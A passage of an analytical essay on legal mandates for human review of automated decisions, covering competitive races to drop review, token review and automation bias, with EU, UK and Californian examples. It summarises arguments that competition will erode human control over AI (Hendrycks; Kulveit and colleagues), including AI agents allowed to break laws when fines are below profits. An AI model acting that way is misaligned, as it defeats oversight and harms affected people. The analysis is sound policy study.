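# Legal Requirements for Human Review of Automated Decisions, and Whether They Can Stop a Race to Full Autonomy

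## What human-review mandates require, and the race they might stop

A human-review mandate is a legal rule requiring a person to review an automated decision, approve it, or be available to reconsider it. France enacted an early one in 1978. The European Union has since written such rules into its data protection, consumer credit and artificial intelligence laws, and some American states have their own. Most are meant to protect the people subject to these decisions. They may also affect competition. If a firm becomes faster and cheaper by dropping human review, its rivals come under pressure to drop it too, and a law that binds all of them could remove that pressure.

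HmbBfDI's *Zwischenbilanz 2025* (2025), a statement from Hamburg's data protection commissioner, describes a financial company whose software rejected credit card applications from several customers with good credit, without any human involvement. When the customers asked for reasons, the company did not explain the refusals adequately. The commissioner fined it €492,000 for the poor explanations, not for the lack of a human reviewer, because European law allows fully automated refusals under narrow conditions.

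A person could have intervened at any of three points in that process. A clerk could have read each file and sent the refusal only if she agreed with it. An employee could have watched the system while it worked, noticed that it was rejecting people with good credit, and overridden it or switched it off. Or the system could have sent the refusal at once, with an employee ready to reopen the file if the customer objected.

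These arrangements differ a good deal in cost. Review before the decision takes a clerk's time on every file and makes every applicant wait. Having one supervisor watch a system that handles thousands of files is cheaper per file, but most files go unread. Review on appeal usually costs least because the lender pays only for reviews of customers who complain. But it helps only those customers, and they need to know what to complain about. The Hamburg customers could not find out why the software had refused them, so they would have had little to argue on appeal.

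*Human rights in the loop* (Crick, 2026) distinguishes the needs of a system's operator from those of the person affected by its decision, and a law can meet one set of needs while neglecting the other. Tom Crick, chief scientific adviser at the UK's culture department, writing in a personal capacity, argues that the operator needs information, time, and real permission to disagree with the system. The person affected needs to know that software played a part, to understand enough to challenge it, and to have somewhere to take the challenge.

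### Four kinds of mandate

Some laws ban fully automated decisions and then list exceptions. The best-known is Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law. It covers solely automated decisions, meaning those made without meaningful human involvement, that have legal or similarly serious effects on a person. It exempts decisions that are necessary for a contract, authorised by law, or based on the person's explicit consent (Rijo, 2026, *Explaining automated decision-making*). A firm can also avoid the ban by having a person review the decision, but the reviewer must have the information, time, competence and authority to change the outcome, and must use them. Approving every score is only a token review, so the decision still counts as solely automated.

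Other laws allow automated decisions but give the person a right to human review on request. The European Parliament and Council's *Directive (EU) 2023/2225* (2023), the EU's new Consumer Credit Directive, gives loan applicants this right when a lender's assessment of their creditworthiness involves automated processing. They can ask for an explanation, give their own view, and request a review of both the assessment and the decision. The right applies more broadly than the GDPR's, because the decision need not be based solely on automated processing. The resulting duty is lighter, since nobody has to look at a file until the applicant asks. According to the preamble, a review need not result in a loan.

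The EU's AI Act instead regulates the system and its staffing. For high-risk systems, which include credit scoring, it requires human oversight by people who can understand, monitor, override and stop the system. The provider, which builds the system, and the deployer, which uses it, share this duty. The Act does not require anyone to read each decision. A lender could comply by having one well-trained supervisor oversee a large volume of files, provided the supervisor can really intervene.

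A sign-off rule, the most personal of the four, requires a named person, usually one who holds a licence and can lose it, to approve a piece of work and answer for it. Under California's Senate Bill 1120 of 2024, for example, a health insurer may use software to process requests for treatment, but only a licensed physician or another qualified health professional may decide that the treatment is not medically necessary.

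| Kind of mandate | Example | Date of the law | Does it apply on 6 December 2026? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ban on solely automated decisions, with exceptions | GDPR, Article 22 | 27 April 2016 | Yes, in the EU, since 25 May 2018 |
| Right to human review on request | Consumer Credit Directive, Article 18 | 18 October 2023 | Since 20 November 2026, but only where national law has implemented it |
| Duty to build and staff systems for human oversight | EU AI Act, Article 14 | 13 June 2024 | No. It starts on 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems and 2 August 2028 for systems inside products |
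| Sign-off by a licensed person | California Senate Bill 1120 | 28 September 2024 | Yes, since 1 January 2025 |

The last column matters for competition because a rule cannot restrain a race until it applies. The AI Act's oversight duty was due to start in August 2026, but the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amends the Act to simplify its implementation, came into force that summer and postponed it. Leaseurope, the European leasing industry's federation, gives the new dates. The EU's most detailed rule on human oversight will therefore not bind any deployer for more than a year.

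The credit rule has a different weakness. It is a directive, so it works through national laws, and member states have adopted those laws at different times. Austria's implementing act took effect on 20 November, according to *EU-Verbraucherkreditrichtlinie* (2026) by Handelsverband, the Austrian retailers' association. Qué!'s *Bruselas da dos meses a España para adaptar el crédito al consumo* (2026) reported in early October that Brussels had given Spain two months to adapt its law. Radar Digital's *BNPL in the EU* (2026) found that Spain and Portugal were still listed as not having finished this work after the rules were due to apply, while Italy had published its decree in January but allowed lenders a period to adapt. Lenders in different member states can therefore face different duties under the same directive.

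The kinds of mandate also overlap, and a country can move from one to another. A person who applies for a loan in the EU may already have rights under the GDPR and the credit directive, and from December 2027 the lender's scoring system will also come under the AI Act. The United Kingdom inherited Article 22 of the GDPR, which bans significant automated decisions with some exceptions, and replaced it on 5 February 2026. Rijo explains that British law now permits such decisions subject to safeguards, with tighter limits where sensitive data such as health records is involved.

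### Where the idea came from

These rules predate modern AI. The Sénat's *Projet de loi relatif à l'informatique, aux fichiers et aux libertés* (1977) is the final text of the French data law of January 1978. Its second article bars courts from basing any decision that involves judging someone's behaviour on an automated profile of that person, and bars administrative and private decisions of this kind from being based solely on such a profile. Rijo's short history mentions only the rule for courts, but the rule for private decisions is the one that applies to banks. The third article gave people the right to know and contest the information and reasoning behind automated results, which is close to what the Hamburg customers sought 47 years later.

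Few countries copied France at first. The rule spread through Article 15 of the EU's 1995 Data Protection Directive, which required every member state to give people a right not to be subject to significant decisions based solely on automated processing that evaluates them. Bygrave (2000), in *Minding the machine*, an early legal analysis of the article, stresses that it did not ban such decisions directly. A state could comply by letting people object, so automated decisions could continue unless someone did. Even after a successful objection, the firm only had to review its criteria critically and could then keep them. The GDPR carried the rule over as Article 22 and added explicit references to profiling.

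The European Commission gave two reasons for the 1995 rule, which Bygrave quotes and which set the terms of later argument. First, if institutions judge people solely by their "data shadow", people lose the capacity to influence decisions that matter to them. Second, a computer's result looks objective, so a human decision-maker may give it too much weight and abandon his or her own responsibility. Psychologists now call this tendency automation bias, and the Commission saw decades ago that adding a person might not be enough because of it.

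Neither reason has anything to do with rivalry between firms. In the preamble to the 2023 credit directive, the European Parliament and Council did say that differences between national laws distort competition among lenders, and that common rules would help create a level playing field. They also worried that large online sellers, if left outside the rules, could offer deferred payment on a vast scale without safeguards and so weaken fair competition. This reasoning resembles concern about a race, but it applies to credit rules as a whole. For human review in particular, they cited the high stakes for the borrower. Lawmakers did not design these mandates mainly to stop a race.

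### The race to full autonomy

Suppose two lenders each use an AI agent to handle loan applications. Each lender is a principal, the person or firm on whose behalf the agent acts, and the agent is its delegate. At first, both lenders have a clerk check every decision before it goes out. The clerks are slower than the software and have to be paid, but they catch some bad decisions.

Now suppose one lender stops checking. It can answer in seconds and use the saved wages to offer a slightly lower rate. Applicants notice the speed and the rate but not the missing review, because a reviewed approval and an unreviewed one look the same from outside. Customers drift away from the second lender, whose managers may think the clerks are well worth having and still conclude that they cannot afford them. Once the second lender stops checking too, the first loses its advantage, and neither lender's decisions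 are reviewed.

Both lenders might have preferred that they both keep clerks to check decisions. Unchecked errors bring complaints and lawsuits, and a scandal at one lender can damage trust in all of them. But neither can go back alone, because the first to bring back its clerks becomes the slower and more expensive lender again. Outsiders cannot easily see whether a lender checks its decisions, so customers do not reward checking, and a mutual promise to keep doing it is fragile. This is the race to full autonomy, in which each competitor removes human review because those that keep it are slower or more expensive.

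The argument depends on two conditions that do not hold everywhere. Review must add expense or delay that customers care about, and part of the harm from unchecked errors must fall on someone other than the firm or arrive too late to affect its choices. If one bad decision would cost a lender more than a year of clerks' salaries, the lender will keep the clerks even if no law requires it. The pressure to drop review should also grow as agents improve. When an agent takes thousands of steps in the time a person needs to read one, requiring approval for each step gives up most of the benefit of using the agent, and if the agent seldom errs, the clerk seems less and less worth paying.

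Firms can also race toward full autonomy without dismissing their last reviewer. A firm can keep its clerk and give her ten times as many files. Every decision still officially has a human reviewer, but she only has time to glance at each one. A mandate that requires only that a person be present would not prevent this.

Commentary on how far firms behave this way is easier to find than measurement. *AI's human in the loop means you*, an opinion article by McClune (2026), describes companies that let experienced staff go to pay for AI and then hired some of them back as contractors, at higher rates, to supervise the software. McClune also recounts a report that several contractors whom OpenAI used to grade its model's answers lost their jobs for having AI do the grading. Crick warns that institutions can come to treat a human's hesitation as a defect to remove. These accounts suggest real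 pressure on review inside organisations. They are weaker evidence that firms drop review because their rivals have done so, and the rehiring is evidence against it, since those companies found that they still needed someone to check.

If the law requires both lenders to keep a clerk, neither gains by dismissing one, and the cost of checking no longer decides who wins the customer. Such a rule is a common minimum, a legal requirement that binds all competitors alike.

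Supporters of such a minimum argue that a human-review mandate can stop the race if it covers every serious competitor and regulators can detect violations. Sceptics reply that the law will keep people in the reviewer's role without ensuring that they meaningfully review decisions. They can cite Green's 2022 study of 41 government oversight policies, which found, according to Crick's summary, that such policies often assign people a task that the evidence suggests they cannot reliably perform. Others would regulate outcomes instead, letting firms choose their methods but holding them responsible for wrongful refusals and other harm whether or not a person looked at the file.

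## The case for one legal minimum that binds all competitors

Even a firm that takes human review seriously cannot afford it if its competitors go without. A common minimum would make review affordable for every firm by requiring it of all of them.

*The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025), an overview of dangers from AI, describes a collective-action problem among AI developers. As they match one another's cuts to safety, they all end up investing less in it than they would like, while their competitive positions stay much the same. If that is right, no company would lose its position under a rule that restored the old standard for all of them. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023) concludes that companies will be more willing to adopt safety measures if regulators hold their competitors to the same standard. It also recommends human oversight of high-stakes decisions, but as a separate proposal.

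Some companies have themselves warned that commercial pressure can lead to carelessness with AI. *Unmitigated?* (2026) collects what large companies have written about AI risks. Wolters Kluwer, a publisher and software company, warned that some vendors may be tempted to cut corners to stay competitive. Palantir, which sells data analysis software, told the Australian government that self-regulation would not be enough to overcome the profit motive for careless use. Companies risk little by writing this about their competitors, so these statements are weak evidence of which rules they would accept for themselves.

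### A worked example

Suppose two firms compete for the same customers. If both review their decisions properly, each earns 10. If neither does, each earns 8, because unchecked errors lose them money and trust. If only one drops review, it earns 13 and its rival earns 6.

| What the firm does | Earnings if the rival reviews | Earnings if the rival has dropped review |
|---|---|---|
| Reviews | 10 | 6 |
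| Drops review, no penalty | 13 | 8 |
| Drops review, expected penalty of 3.1 | 9.9 | 4.9 |

Without a law, a firm does better by dropping review, whatever its rival does. It gets 13 instead of 10 if the rival keeps review, and 8 instead of 6 if the rival drops it. Both firms therefore drop review and get 8 each, when they would have got 10 each if both had kept it.

A law changes the result if the expected penalty for breaking it, which is the fine multiplied by the chance of having to pay it, is above 3. Reviewing then becomes the better choice whatever the rival does, and both firms go back to earning 10. If the regulator catches one violator in ten, the fine must exceed 30, or three times what a firm earns when both review.

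A weaker penalty can leave a firm that obeys the law worse off than if there were no law. Suppose the expected penalty is 2.5. If its rival keeps human review, a firm earns 10.5 by dropping review and 10 by keeping it. If its rival has already dropped review, the firm earns 5.5 by dropping it too and 6 by keeping it. One firm therefore breaks the law, while the other obeys it and earns 6.

Because real firms compete year after year, the threat of losing later earnings can keep them reviewing decisions even without a law. In the example, a firm that drops review gains 3 at once, then loses 2 in every later period, once its rival has dropped review too. The later losses are enough to deter the firm if it values the next period's earnings at more than 60% of this period's. But this works only if the rival notices promptly, and in a market with dozens of lenders nobody knows whom to punish. The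 case for a law is therefore stronger in crowded markets where outsiders can't see whether a firm reviews its decisions than in a market of two firms that know each other well.

These numbers also rest on the assumption that review is worth its cost. *To regulate or not* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2019) uses a mathematical model of a race for supremacy in AI to examine when safety rules help. When the race can be won quickly, competitors that ignore safety are bound to win, which harms society, so regulation appears necessary. In some slower races, however, society does better if competitors take risks than if they comply with safety rules. Lending has no finishing line, so the model applies to it only loosely. But safety rules can do harm in lending too. If clerks catch very few errors, forcing every lender to employ them only makes loans slower and more expensive.

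### The third choice: token review

Firms under a mandate can also turn to token review, for example by giving a reviewer too many files to read. Suppose token review earns a firm 12.5 against a rival that reviews properly. That is slightly less than the 13 it would earn by dropping review altogether, because it still pays the reviewer's wages.

Inspectors will find token review much harder to detect, since every file carries a name and an approval. If they recognise it 1% of the time, the fine must exceed 250, or 25 times what a firm earns when both review, to cancel the gain of 2.5. Many firms could not pay that much, and the part of a fine that a firm cannot pay does not deter it. A fine of 31, enough to stop open violations at a 10% chance of detection, would cost a token reviewer 0.31 on average and leave it with 12.19.

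So a mandate can lead firms to compete by making reviews less thorough instead of skipping them. Larger fines are one response, but better detection may be more practical. With the fine still at 31, inspectors would need to catch just over 8% of token reviewers. They might manage that if firms had to record how long each review took and how often the reviewer changed the result.

### When both firms gain from dropping review

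The example so far assumes that errors hurt the firms that make them, but often they do not. An applicant whom a lender wrongly refuses bears most of the harm herself and may never learn that the lender made a mistake. If we represent this by having each firm earn 11 instead of 8 when neither reviews, with the other numbers unchanged, the firms together earn 22 without review and 20 with it. They no longer gain from a rule that requires both to review, because applicants bear the harm from the errors.

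A mandate may still be justified because it protects applicants, but it now works against the firms' joint interest and is harder to enforce. An expected penalty of 4 is enough to preserve review where both firms already do it, since a firm that dropped it alone would earn 9 instead of 10. The same penalty would not restore review once both have stopped, because a firm that restarted alone would earn 6, while one that continued without review would earn 7 after the penalty. Restoring review would require an expected penalty above 5. Legislators who think outsiders bear most of the harm therefore have a reason to act before firms dismiss their reviewers.

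Firms' attitudes to the law should also differ between the two versions. In the first, repealing an enforced mandate would lower each firm's payoff by 2, so firms should want to keep it. In the second, repeal would raise each firm's payoff by 1, so they have reason to lobby for it. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a survey of 272 experts, includes a comment that race dynamics directly increase lobbying for deregulation.

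In California, the state's Chamber of Commerce led a broad coalition of industry groups against SB 947, which bars employers from relying solely on software to discipline or dismiss workers, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 947* (2026). That fits the second version better than the first, since employers trapped in a race should have welcomed the bill. The evidence is not conclusive, because employers may also oppose a rule that is badly drafted or that competitors in other states escape. Capitol Weekly's *Shaping AI’s effect on employment in California* reports that the Chamber complained that the bill undid compromises from an earlier version.

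### Who makes the argument

Campaigners for human review seldom describe it as a way to stop a race to full autonomy. When California's governor signed SB 947 and other workplace bills on 30 September 2026, the California Federation of Labor Unions (2026), which had sponsored them, spoke of human control over the technology, limits on surveillance and putting workers first. Its president, Lorena Gonzalez, had argued in an earlier press release from the Office of Senator Jerry McNerney that employers faced no restrictions on using AI to discipline and fire people. McNerney, the author of SB 947, told Capitol Weekly that he wanted employers to use these systems, but with human oversight and without tremendous expense.

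The unions did reject self-regulation, which the White House had praised the day before. The collective-action argument supports them on that point. Some of the laws they backed would also work as common minimums, whatever their supporters' reasons. One requires businesses to provide a human customer service representative within 15 minutes of a request. A company that staffs its phones need not worry that a competitor under the same law will save money by having no staff to answer calls.

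European digital-rights groups base their case on rights. In 2025 the European Commission proposed to loosen Article 22 of the GDPR in its Digital Omnibus package. EDRi's *Beyond Simplification*, from a network of such groups, defends the article as a systemic limit on automation, meant to stop automated decisions from becoming normal where they affect people's life chances. AK Europa's *Digital Omnibus Package* (2026), from the Brussels office of the Austrian Chamber of Labour, warns that the change would lead to a large increase in automated decisions. It also suggests that competition may raise standards rather than lower them if companies have to tell customers fully how they use personal data. The same could happen with human review if customers could see it and cared about it.

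European legislators come closer to the competitive argument. The European Parliament's *Digitalisation, artificial intelligence and algorithmic management in the workplace* (2025), a resolution asking the Commission for new law, calls for a level playing field for responsible AI at work and for people to manage the technology. It builds on Article 22 of the GDPR and the AI Act's rules on human oversight. Parliament adopted it by 451 votes to 45, with 153 abstentions. In a study for Parliament's research service, De Micheli, Dente and colleagues (2025) wrote that common rules would make competition between companies more even and the law more certain. According to Agence Europe's *Algorithmic management at work, European Commission keeps its intentions vague*, the Commission answered that any EU action would have to promote a level playing field.

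That phrase supports equal rules, but it does not show how strict they should be. Competition is just as even when no employer has to review decisions as when every employer does. The Parliament's resolution also warns that failing to deploy AI could harm European growth, and notes that 64% of small and medium-sized firms regard regulatory obstacles or administrative burdens as their biggest problem. To decide how strict the rules should be, legislators also need to argue that firms or the public are better off with review than without it.

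### The wider fear of losing human control

The collective-action argument also appears in a broader debate about whether competition will push people out of important decisions altogether. In *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, Hendrycks (2023), of the Center for AI Safety, argues that natural selection works on anything that varies, passes on its traits, and spreads at different rates depending on those traits, and that AI agents meet all three conditions. Hendrycks expects companies to copy the agents that help them compete best, which may not be the safest ones. He imagines that people will at first check the agents' work carefully. After months or years without needing to correct anything, companies will remove the checks to become more efficient, and those that keep them will lose out to those that don't.

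A common legal minimum can remove one of the two causes in this story, the fear of a faster rival. It does nothing about the other, the boredom of a reviewer who has found no errors for a year. She may stop looking for them even though the law still requires a human reviewer.

Hendrycks recommends more research on AI safety, withholding legal rights from AIs for the next several decades, and cooperation between companies and between nations to eliminate competitive pressures. He does not propose a human-review mandate, but he would regulate AI as the United States regulates aviation, where a government agency approves each new aircraft design before it enters service. He credits that system with a 95% fall in American commercial aviation deaths over 20 years, but wants AI regulators to act before accidents rather than after them. This kind of approval applies equally to every manufacturer,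 so it is a common minimum, but it covers the product rather than each decision.

In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) include mandatory human oversight among their remedies. But they expect firms that maintain strict oversight to be at a significant disadvantage against those that hand control to AI, possibly until they can no longer compete. Governments add to this disadvantage by taxing and regulating human labour heavily and AI hardly at all, which makes human reviewers comparatively more expensive. Firms also stop investing in people who can do a task once they expect to automate it, so a lender could find that it has stopped training competent reviewers by the time a law requires them.

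Their proposed rules would require human oversight of critical decisions, limit AI autonomy in some fields, and restrict AI ownership of assets. They would tax AI revenue, partly to subsidise human participation in important sectors. In the worked example, a subsidy of more than 3 to each firm that reviews would have the same effect as an expected penalty of more than 3, but someone would still have to tell real review from token review before paying. They also want to develop AI delegates that can represent people's interests faithfully while keeping pace with the competition.

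Kulveit and colleagues nevertheless expect rules that limit AI's influence to be mostly stopgaps. The more value a rule sacrifices, the more firms gain by evading it, and countries that adopt it may fall behind those that do not. Both objections apply to the example. If better software raises the gain from 3 to 6 for a firm that is the only one to drop review, the fine needed to deter it doubles from 30 to 60 at the same rate of detection. A mandate that works today can therefore fail later even if the law and its enforcement stay the same.

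*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of such gradual scenarios, points out that they all assume uninterrupted technological progress. AI has kept improving quickly since both papers appeared, but that supports only one part of their forecasts. Both papers argue from incentives, and neither measures how many firms have dropped human review because a rival did.

### What users do when no law requires review

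The best data on how people review AI voluntarily come from software development. Claude Code, an agent made by the AI company Anthropic, writes and runs code on the user's computer. It used to ask for permission before each action by default, and human-review mandates generally did not require users to keep that default.

As they gained experience, many Claude Code users partly replaced approval of each step with supervision. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) describes a gradual shift towards letting the agent work alone, which the company attributes partly to growing trust. Users with fewer than 50 sessions approved everything automatically about 20% of the time, and by 750 sessions the share had passed 40%, according to Resilient Cyber's *The Human in the Loop Illusion*. Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic’s Claude Code*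 adds that experienced users also interrupted the agent more often.

Later figures in Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) show how little step-by-step review was left. A quarter of interactive sessions began with permission checks switched off, and 62% of users had at some point switched them off or told the agent not to ask again about certain commands. When the agent did ask, users approved 97% of individual actions, but they rejected 39% of plans. This suggests that people keep the reviews they find useful and approve the others with little scrutiny.

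Anthropic also tested whether human approval stops dangerous commands. It paid 1,053 professional testers to work with the agent and replaced one permission request per session with a plainly dangerous command. The testers stopped 13.6% of these commands, while an automated check stopped 89% of them. The testers' rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more requests. In August 2026 the company made the automated check the default for new sessions on several of its plans, but still recommended that people review high-stakes changes to live systems.

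Anthropic sells the product and had an interest in the result, and testers in an artificial environment had less to lose than programmers working on their own code. Even so, the usage figures are good evidence that voluntary review declines. They are much weaker evidence of a race, because most of these users were avoiding interruptions and the figures don't show that they feared a competitor. The automated check may still provide a competitive advantage. Among business customers that adopted it, people who used it submitted about 25% more finished code changes, but they chose the new mode and may already have been more productive.

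The experiment also complicates the case for a common minimum. A law requiring every software company to keep a person approving each command would have stopped the race at a point where that person missed more than five in six dangerous commands.

### Four conditions

Even where review is worth having, the argument holds only under conditions of coverage, detection, penalty and uniformity.

Coverage means the law binds every firm that could take the customer. If the law leaves one firm out, that firm drops review and earns 13, while a rival that must keep it earns 6, less than the 8 it would have earned with no law. Exceptions can have the same effect. EDRi warns that under the Commission's proposal, a company could design its service around automated decisions and then claim that automation is necessary for the contract. Competitors that had kept their reviewers would then have a reason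 to redesign their services too.

Detection depends on regulators doing their job, and regulators have their own incentives. *Trust AI Regulation?* (2024) models the choices of users, AI developers and regulators as a game. It finds that reliable regulators are indispensable and suggests that government rewards or a reputation worth protecting can keep them reliable. Checking human review is unusually hard because regulators have to establish whether someone thought about a decision, and the file may look the same whether or not they did.

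The penalty, multiplied by the chance of detection, must exceed the gain from breaking the rule. The June 2026 version of SB 947 set a penalty of $500 per violation. At a 10% chance of detection, the expected penalty is $50 per unlawful dismissal, which is probably less than the cost of an hour or two of an investigator's time. Most of the deterrence would therefore have to come from the damages that the bill also let workers seek. Software may make such calculations routine. Hendrycks describes companies that, instead of telling their AI agents "don't break the law", allow them to break it when the fines do not exceed the profits.

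Uniformity requires the same duty and similar enforcement wherever the competitors operate. Suppose two countries both set a fine of 31, but one catches 10% of violators and the other 2%. The expected penalty is 3.1 in the first country and 0.62 in the second, so a firm in the second country that drops review while its rival keeps it still earns 12.38. *Trust AI Regulation?* notes that companies can also move to avoid burdensome rules, and governments that fear losing them may relax those rules in advance. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) calls the claim that nations must abandon safety oversight to win the AI race "Regulation Sacrifice". A government that accepts this claim will lower its legal minimum for the same reason that the second lender dismissed its clerks.

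## The case that required review becomes a formality

Even if every lender in every country obeyed the law and kept its clerks, applicants would benefit only if the clerks changed some of the wrong decisions. Several scholars of law and technology expect clerks instead to approve nearly everything the software recommends, or to overrule it for bad reasons, while courts and lawmakers continue to treat the result as human judgment.

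In 2019 Ben Wagner, then at the Vienna University of Economics and Business, called one form of token review "quasi-automation". It means using people as "a basic rubber-stamping mechanism" in a process that software otherwise runs alone, according to SmarterArticles' *No Robo Bosses Act* (2026), an essay on California's SB 947. Wagner warned that rules written for purely automated decisions do not apply once people rubber-stamp those decisions. A firm could then escape such a rule by having one employee approve the software's decisions without checking them.

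Under British law, organisations can still avoid some safeguards by involving a person in automated decisions. Huq (2026) explains in *The Machine Recommends, the Official Signs* that since February, people subject to a significant, solely automated decision have had a right to learn about it, make representations, obtain human intervention and contest it. These safeguards do not cover decisions with meaningful human involvement, even where AI materially influences the outcome. Organisations therefore have a reason to call their reviewers' work meaningful whether or not it is.

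### Green's two claims

*The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (Green, 2021) examined 41 laws, bills and other policy documents from around the world. Twenty restricted solely automated decisions. Fourteen stressed that officials must keep their discretion, and seven went further and called for "meaningful" human involvement. Green concluded that people cannot reliably do the job these policies give them, and that the policies make flawed systems look acceptable.

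Either problem could exist without the other. If an agency chose its software on the merits and never mentioned the reviewers, their failures would not have helped to justify it. Green argues that the second problem would remain even if the reviewers were perfect. If officers caught every false match from a facial recognition system, a police force would find it easier to defend the system, even though many critics object to the surveillance itself.

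On the first claim, Green found that none of the policies defined meaningful involvement, but they shared three ideas of what it requires. Reviewers should be able to disagree with the software, understand how it works, and weigh all the relevant information for themselves. The research he collected suggests that people struggle with each. People who could override an algorithm were usually wrong about when to do so. Explanations of the algorithm's reasoning did not help them use its predictions, and sometimes led them to trust wrong ones. Many kept deferring to automated systems even after training and explicit instructions to check them.

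Green also cites an exception. Staff in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, who used an algorithm to help decide which reports of child neglect to investigate, overrode many of its errors. His claim is therefore about what usually happens, and legislators who want to keep human review would benefit from asking what those staff had that others lacked.

For the second claim, Green relies partly on *State v. Loomis*, a 2016 case in which the Wisconsin Supreme Court let judges use COMPAS, a commercial risk score, in sentencing. The court worried about errors and bias in the score, but answered that judges could use their discretion. It upheld Loomis's sentence because the trial judge would have imposed the same one without the score. Green calls this circular, because the score is useless if it can't change any sentence, and the court's worries return if it can. Austria's public employment service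 made a similar argument for an algorithm that helps decide what support job seekers receive. It praised the algorithm as objective and precise, but told critics that it was only a "second opinion" for a human adviser.

### Who takes the blame

When a system with a human reviewer fails, the reviewer is often the easiest person to blame. Elish's *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019) examines several high-profile accidents involving automated systems and their media coverage. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. Elish argues that the nearest human operator similarly absorbs the moral and legal responsibility for a failure, which protects the technology and the organisation behind it. Slate's *Why do blame humans when automation fails?* (2016) gives airline pilots as an example. Software controls a modern aircraft for most of a flight, but American regulations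 make the pilots legally responsible for all of it.

Green describes a case from Detroit, where police wrongly arrested a Black man after a facial recognition system matched him to a suspect. The three companies behind the system blamed its users. The police chief blamed "sloppy" investigative work, and the force disciplined the detective and his commanding officer. But the chief had said that the system was wrong 96% of the time. Green accepts that the detective could have investigated more thoroughly, but the chief and the companies had given him such an unreliable tool.

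Blame of this kind also changes a firm's incentives. In the earlier worked example, a firm earned 0.5 less from token review than from dropping review. If having a clerk to blame saves the firm more than that in damages and lost trust, token review becomes more profitable than no review, even without a fine. A badly designed mandate can then give firms protection from blame that they would have been willing to pay for.

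Whether a reviewer has failed also depends on what she was there to do. *Humans in the Loop* (Crootof, Kaminski and Price, 2023) sets out the many roles people may play in such systems. Crick lists some of them: correcting errors, justifying decisions, taking responsibility for them, slowing a process down, and dealing with the people it affects. A clerk who rarely corrects the software may still be useful to an applicant who needs someone to talk to. But each role requires different training and powers, and a law that only requires a human does not specify which role she has.

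Crootof and colleagues criticise the "MABA-MABA" approach, named after engineers' lists of what "men are better at" and what "machines are better at". A legislator who follows it sees that software lacks judgment, adds a person to supply it, and expects the strengths of both. They argue that combining people and software creates its own problems, so lawmakers should regulate the whole arrangement, including the reviewer's working conditions.

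### How the work wears down

A clerk who reads 40 files in an eight-hour day has 12 minutes for each. If her employer gives her 400 a day, she has 72 seconds. According to a LexBlog (2026) article on AI in legal practice, software produces results far faster than anyone can evaluate them, so the reviewer becomes a bottleneck and the organisation trims the review, sometimes informally. Scrutiny falls further as people come to trust the system.

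Legislators could limit the number of files per reviewer as part of a common minimum. That would give up much of the saving from automation, since 400 files at 12 minutes each need ten clerks. In *How AI can Learn from the Law*, Cohen, Babic and Gerke (2023) propose a cheaper answer, in which human experts review only the decisions that people appeal. Each appeal could then get proper attention. Green objects that review after the fact can be slow, so a wrong decision may do harm before anyone corrects it.

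More time would not remove automation bias, and training only partly helps. The bias causes two kinds of error. In an omission error, a clerk overlooks a forged payslip because the software did not flag it. In a commission error, she follows the software's advice to refuse a loan even though the payslip in front of her shows enough income.

A more promising remedy is to have the clerk record her own view before she sees the software's. Green cites experiments in which this improved the decisions people made with an algorithm's help. But it takes longer, because the clerk has to work through the whole file as if there were no software. If she has only 72 seconds, her first view will be a guess, and she may drop it as soon as the recommendation appears. A lender could save time by asking for a first view on only a random sample of files, but that would not protect applicants outside the sample.

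Even a careful reviewer may have nothing to check the software against. In 2018 a lawyer for Amazon told American labour officials that the company's system tracked warehouse workers' productivity and generated warnings and dismissals without input from supervisors. Amazon replied to press reports that supervisors could override it. Its Baltimore warehouse, which had about 2,500 full-time workers, dismissed about 300 of them for inefficiency in just over a year. These figures don't include how often supervisors stepped in, so they don't show whether supervisors could override the system in practice. SmarterArticles, which retells the case, asks what a human decision amounts to when the reviewer has only the machine's own numbers. A supervisor cannot tell from a record of idle minutes that a conveyor belt had broken. The obvious remedy is to give reviewers separate evidence, which SB 947 will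 require when an employer relies primarily on software to discipline or dismiss someone.

Reviewers also have reasons not to override the system. Allegheny County required staff to write a justification and get a supervisor's approval before they overrode its algorithm. If a clerk who reviews a loan file every 72 seconds had to spend 15 minutes on a similar process, she would fall more than 12 files behind each time she disagreed, while agreeing would take one click. Her mistakes are also more visible when she overrides the system. If she overrides a refusal and the borrower defaults, the bad loan is recorded as her decision. If she approves a wrongful refusal, the applicant goes elsewhere and her employer may never learn of the mistake.

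Removing the extra work of disagreeing would not solve this, because some people override software out of prejudice. Managers could ask for written reasons for overrides and for a random sample of approvals. That would make the effort of agreeing and disagreeing more equal, and let supervisors review both.

The last step, in which reviewers lose the skill to check the software, takes longest. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge pointed out in 1983 that automating the routine part of a job leaves people with the harder part and less practice at it. Organisations usually adopt software because it outperforms their staff in some respect, and then ask the same staff to check its work, which Bainbridge called "an impossible task". A lender could slow this loss of skill by having its clerks decide some applications from start to finish without software. But this would cost money and make those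 applicants wait longer, so the practice is more likely to last if the law requires it of all lenders.

These pressures reinforce one another. A hurried clerk finds few errors, her manager takes this as proof that the software is good, and the manager then raises the quota.

### Evidence from agencies, banks and employers

Studies from before 2025 showed that human reviewers can fail by trusting a system too much or by overriding it badly. In a 2020 study that Green cites, London police officers judged a live facial recognition system's matches to be correct at three times the true rate. Judges in several parts of the United States often overrode recommendations to release defendants before trial, which kept more people in jail, and they often treated Black defendants more harshly than white defendants with the same risk score. People can disagree about whether a given defendant should have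 been released, but the racial difference is hard to defend, so a high override rate does not by itself show that review is working well.

The European Commission's Joint Research Centre later tested human review on hiring and lending professionals. In *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues first recruited 528 people in Italy and Germany to play applicants. They measured how well the applicants worked by having them add up sets of four numbers for five minutes, and how reliably they repaid by lending them money in a game that tripled it and let them choose how much to return.

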